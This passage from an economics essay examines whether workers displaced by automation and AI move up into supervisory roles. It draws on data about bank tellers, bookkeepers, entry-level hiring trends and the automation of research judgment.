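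Over 28 years, people in declining occupations lost on average no more than 2 to 5 per cent of their total earnings, or roughly seven to seventeen months' pay. The loss came from lower earnings while working, fewer years in work, and more time unemployed or retraining. Workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost considerably more, according to an earlier version of the study (2019).

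These losses are much smaller than many people fear when an occupation disappears. But on average, displaced workers earned slightly less than similar people in other occupations, which suggests that automation didn't usually move them up. Some may still have become supervisors. The worst-paid workers were the most exposed, as in Cortes's American data.

The occupations also shrank for many reasons besides machines, and the decline took decades, which gave workers time to retrain, change employers or retire.

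### Bank tellers since the cash machine

Kupor's example is bank tellers, whose numbers held steady after cash machines arrived because banks opened more branches. This is the favourite counterexample to fears about automation, and the economist James Bessen made it well known in *Learning by Doing* (2015). If each branch needs two tellers instead of three, a bank needs 50% more branches to employ the same number of tellers.

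According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the number of American bank branches rose sharply to a peak of more than 90,000 in 2010, then fell by roughly 20,000. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. Since tellers declined by a larger share than branches did, the remaining branches probably employ fewer tellers each.

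The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bank tellers to keep falling. In *Tellers*, it projects a 13 per cent drop, from 339,200 jobs in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. One reason is that newer cash machines can issue cards and detect counterfeit notes. The bureau expects these machines to reduce demand for tellers, but also to let tellers "focus on only the most complex customer service tasks", as we would expect if offloading routine work frees people for higher-order thinking.

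Experienced tellers may become head tellers, who set work schedules and deal with difficult problems, and some become loan officers, whose median pay is $76,690 a year compared with $43,030 for tellers. But loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree, while tellers typically need only a high school diploma. A bank that closes branches also needs fewer head tellers. The bureau's figures don't show how many tellers have made either move.

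The extra demand preserved tellers' jobs for decades, until online banking removed much of the need for the branches where they worked.

### How many overseers a business needs

In the shop with self-checkout kiosks, all four cashiers could become overseers only if demand quadrupled. Smaller growth saves some of the posts. Suppose ten people each process 100 invoices a day, and an AI system then lets one overseer take responsibility for 1,000. Keeping all ten as overseers would take tenfold growth in demand. If demand triples, the business needs three, so seven of the original ten have to find other work even if the employer fills every post from within. In general,

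supervisory posts = former workers × growth in demand ÷ number of workers whose output one overseer covers.

With ten former workers, threefold growth and an overseer who covers the work of ten, this gives 10 × 3 ÷ 10 = 3.

Demand that rises by 7 per cent a year takes about 16 years to triple and 34 years to grow tenfold. The software may improve in the meantime. If each overseer eventually covers the work of twenty people, tripled demand supports only one and a half posts.

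Cheaper processing could increase demand faster than that, as cheaper branches once did for banks. The size of the increase depends on the work. A company has little use for more invoices than it has purchases, but it might commission far more market research if each study cost a tenth as much. In work like market research, Licklider's observation that clerical work limits the questions people ask supports the case for supervisory jobs.

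The calculation limits the number of overseers, not total employment. The same business might hire people to visit customers or design products, and some of the seven might find good jobs with other employers. Those outcomes would be welcome, but they would not fulfill the promise that people will move up to direct the machines that replaced them.

In one small example, video kiosks let a single bank teller serve customers at several cash machines from one location. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the kiosks to reduce the number of tellers that banks need.

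### Better pay for fewer people

Autor and Thompson (2026) theorize in *Expertise* that automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others, depending on whether the machine takes over the easier or the harder part of the job.

Ten bookkeepers might each spend four days a week entering figures and one day finding out why the accounts don't balance. If software enters the figures, the work that remains is harder on average. Fewer people can do it, so those who can may earn more. But it fills only two full-time jobs, unless the employer finds more problems for bookkeepers to solve.

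When a machine takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do the job, and the extra competition tends to lower pay. Taxi drivers, for example, once had to memorise a city but can now follow a navigation app. The model in *Expertise* therefore predicts that pay and employment will often move in opposite directions. Wages should rise and fewer people should qualify when automation raises the expertise a job requires, and the reverse should happen when automation lowers it.

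Actual bookkeepers fit the first pattern. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* reports that between 1980 and 2018, as computers took over many of their tasks, employment of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by a third while their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40 per cent. If hours per worker stayed the same, their total real pay fell by about 7 per cent.

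This supports the idea that offloading routine tasks can leave people with more valuable work, but it doesn't show that the average bookkeeper moved up to such work. Average pay can also rise because the lowest-paid people leave. If equal numbers of bookkeepers earn $20, $25 and $30 an hour, the average is $25, and it rises to $27.50 when the lowest-paid third leave, although nobody has had a raise. Departures alone are unlikely to explain a 40 per cent increase, but they may explain part of it.

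Automation can also come with new kinds of work. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that had first appeared since 1970. The article attributes the higher pay in such jobs to the new and scarce expertise they require. The pay makes these jobs attractive to displaced workers, but the jobs are hard to get because few people have that expertise.

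This difficulty could be common, according to a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. More than 70 per cent of the declining jobs would be in the bottom two-fifths by pay, while most of the growing jobs would be better paid. Only about 1.6 million of these workers, or one in seven, could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

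Those figures depend on assumptions about how quickly employers adopt the technology, and the estimate of 11 million could be as low as 6 million or as high as 16 million. They also include moves into healthcare and construction as well as management, so the number who could easily move into supervision would be smaller.

### Junior jobs, where supervisors learn

People usually learn to supervise work by first doing it, and the research on pilots suggests that someone who only watches a machine may not develop or keep the skills needed to correct it. Employers who hire fewer beginners could therefore reduce the supply of future supervisors, even if they dismiss no one.

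Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee calls occupations such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service representative "Gateway" jobs because they lead to higher-paid work. It argues that AI could reduce both the number of these jobs and what people learn in them. Someone learns how a business deals with its customers by drafting its routine letters, and may learn less by forwarding letters that AI has drafted.

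The first of these effects may already have begun. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

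They name AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates also make employers more cautious, and many companies hired unusually heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. The estimate also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old rate. Job advertisements provide somewhat more specific evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

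The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. The study ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, the shortfall had been 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

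The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring less. Young people in the most exposed jobs had not become more likely to leave or lose them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses from AI across the economy. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for all workers in their sample.

Among young workers, employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. The researchers suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from courses and manuals more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, AI is a substitute for beginners but makes experienced workers more valuable.

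Critics responded immediately to the first version of the study, according to Fortune (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) accepted that young people in these occupations were struggling but argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation. One objection is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT. Another is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and some occupations may be more sensitive to rates than others.

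In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied to the second objection, arguing that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their August revision tests the interest-rate explanation and several others. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

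| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Allowing for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Allowing for education halves it, and the last two estimates become small enough that they could be due to chance. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire in college, allowing for education also removes part of AI's effect. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

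The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which include few very small firms and overrepresent exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused. The evidence that young people have had more trouble entering these occupations is stronger than the evidence that AI is responsible.

Whatever the cause, a long period of reduced hiring would leave fewer people with the experience to supervise this work in the 2040s. Employers could partly make up for that by training beginners on simulated or past cases, as airlines train pilots in flight simulators, but they would have to pay people to do work that a machine could do more cheaply.

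### Whether the higher roles will stay human

Even a worker who gets a supervisory post may not keep it, because companies are also automating deciding what to do and judging the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Research involves choosing problems, planning and interpreting results, which is much of what supporters of the claim expect people to do with their freed time.

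People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate also relies on ratings by the company's own models, and an AI developer has more expertise and more reason to automate its work than most employers do. But the speed of the change makes it risky to plan a career around directing AI as people do now.

AI is less good at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for human judges. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from that. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so improvements in other abilities had not carried over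 to this one.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. It is still relevant to supervisory jobs, since a manager choosing between two plans usually has to decide before anyone knows how either will turn out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly. If the gap persists, people will keep an advantage longest in work where no one can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

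That might not help displaced workers. Much of the supervision closest to their old jobs consists of checks with clear answers, such as whether an invoice matches an order, and software can do many of those checks. A claims clerk may know enough to check claims but lack the experience to decide which risks an insurer should cover, and that decision is more likely to stay with people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. A slower pace would give displaced workers more time to gain qualifications and experience. The Swedish workers had decades to adjust, but those who had started on the lowest pay still lost the most.
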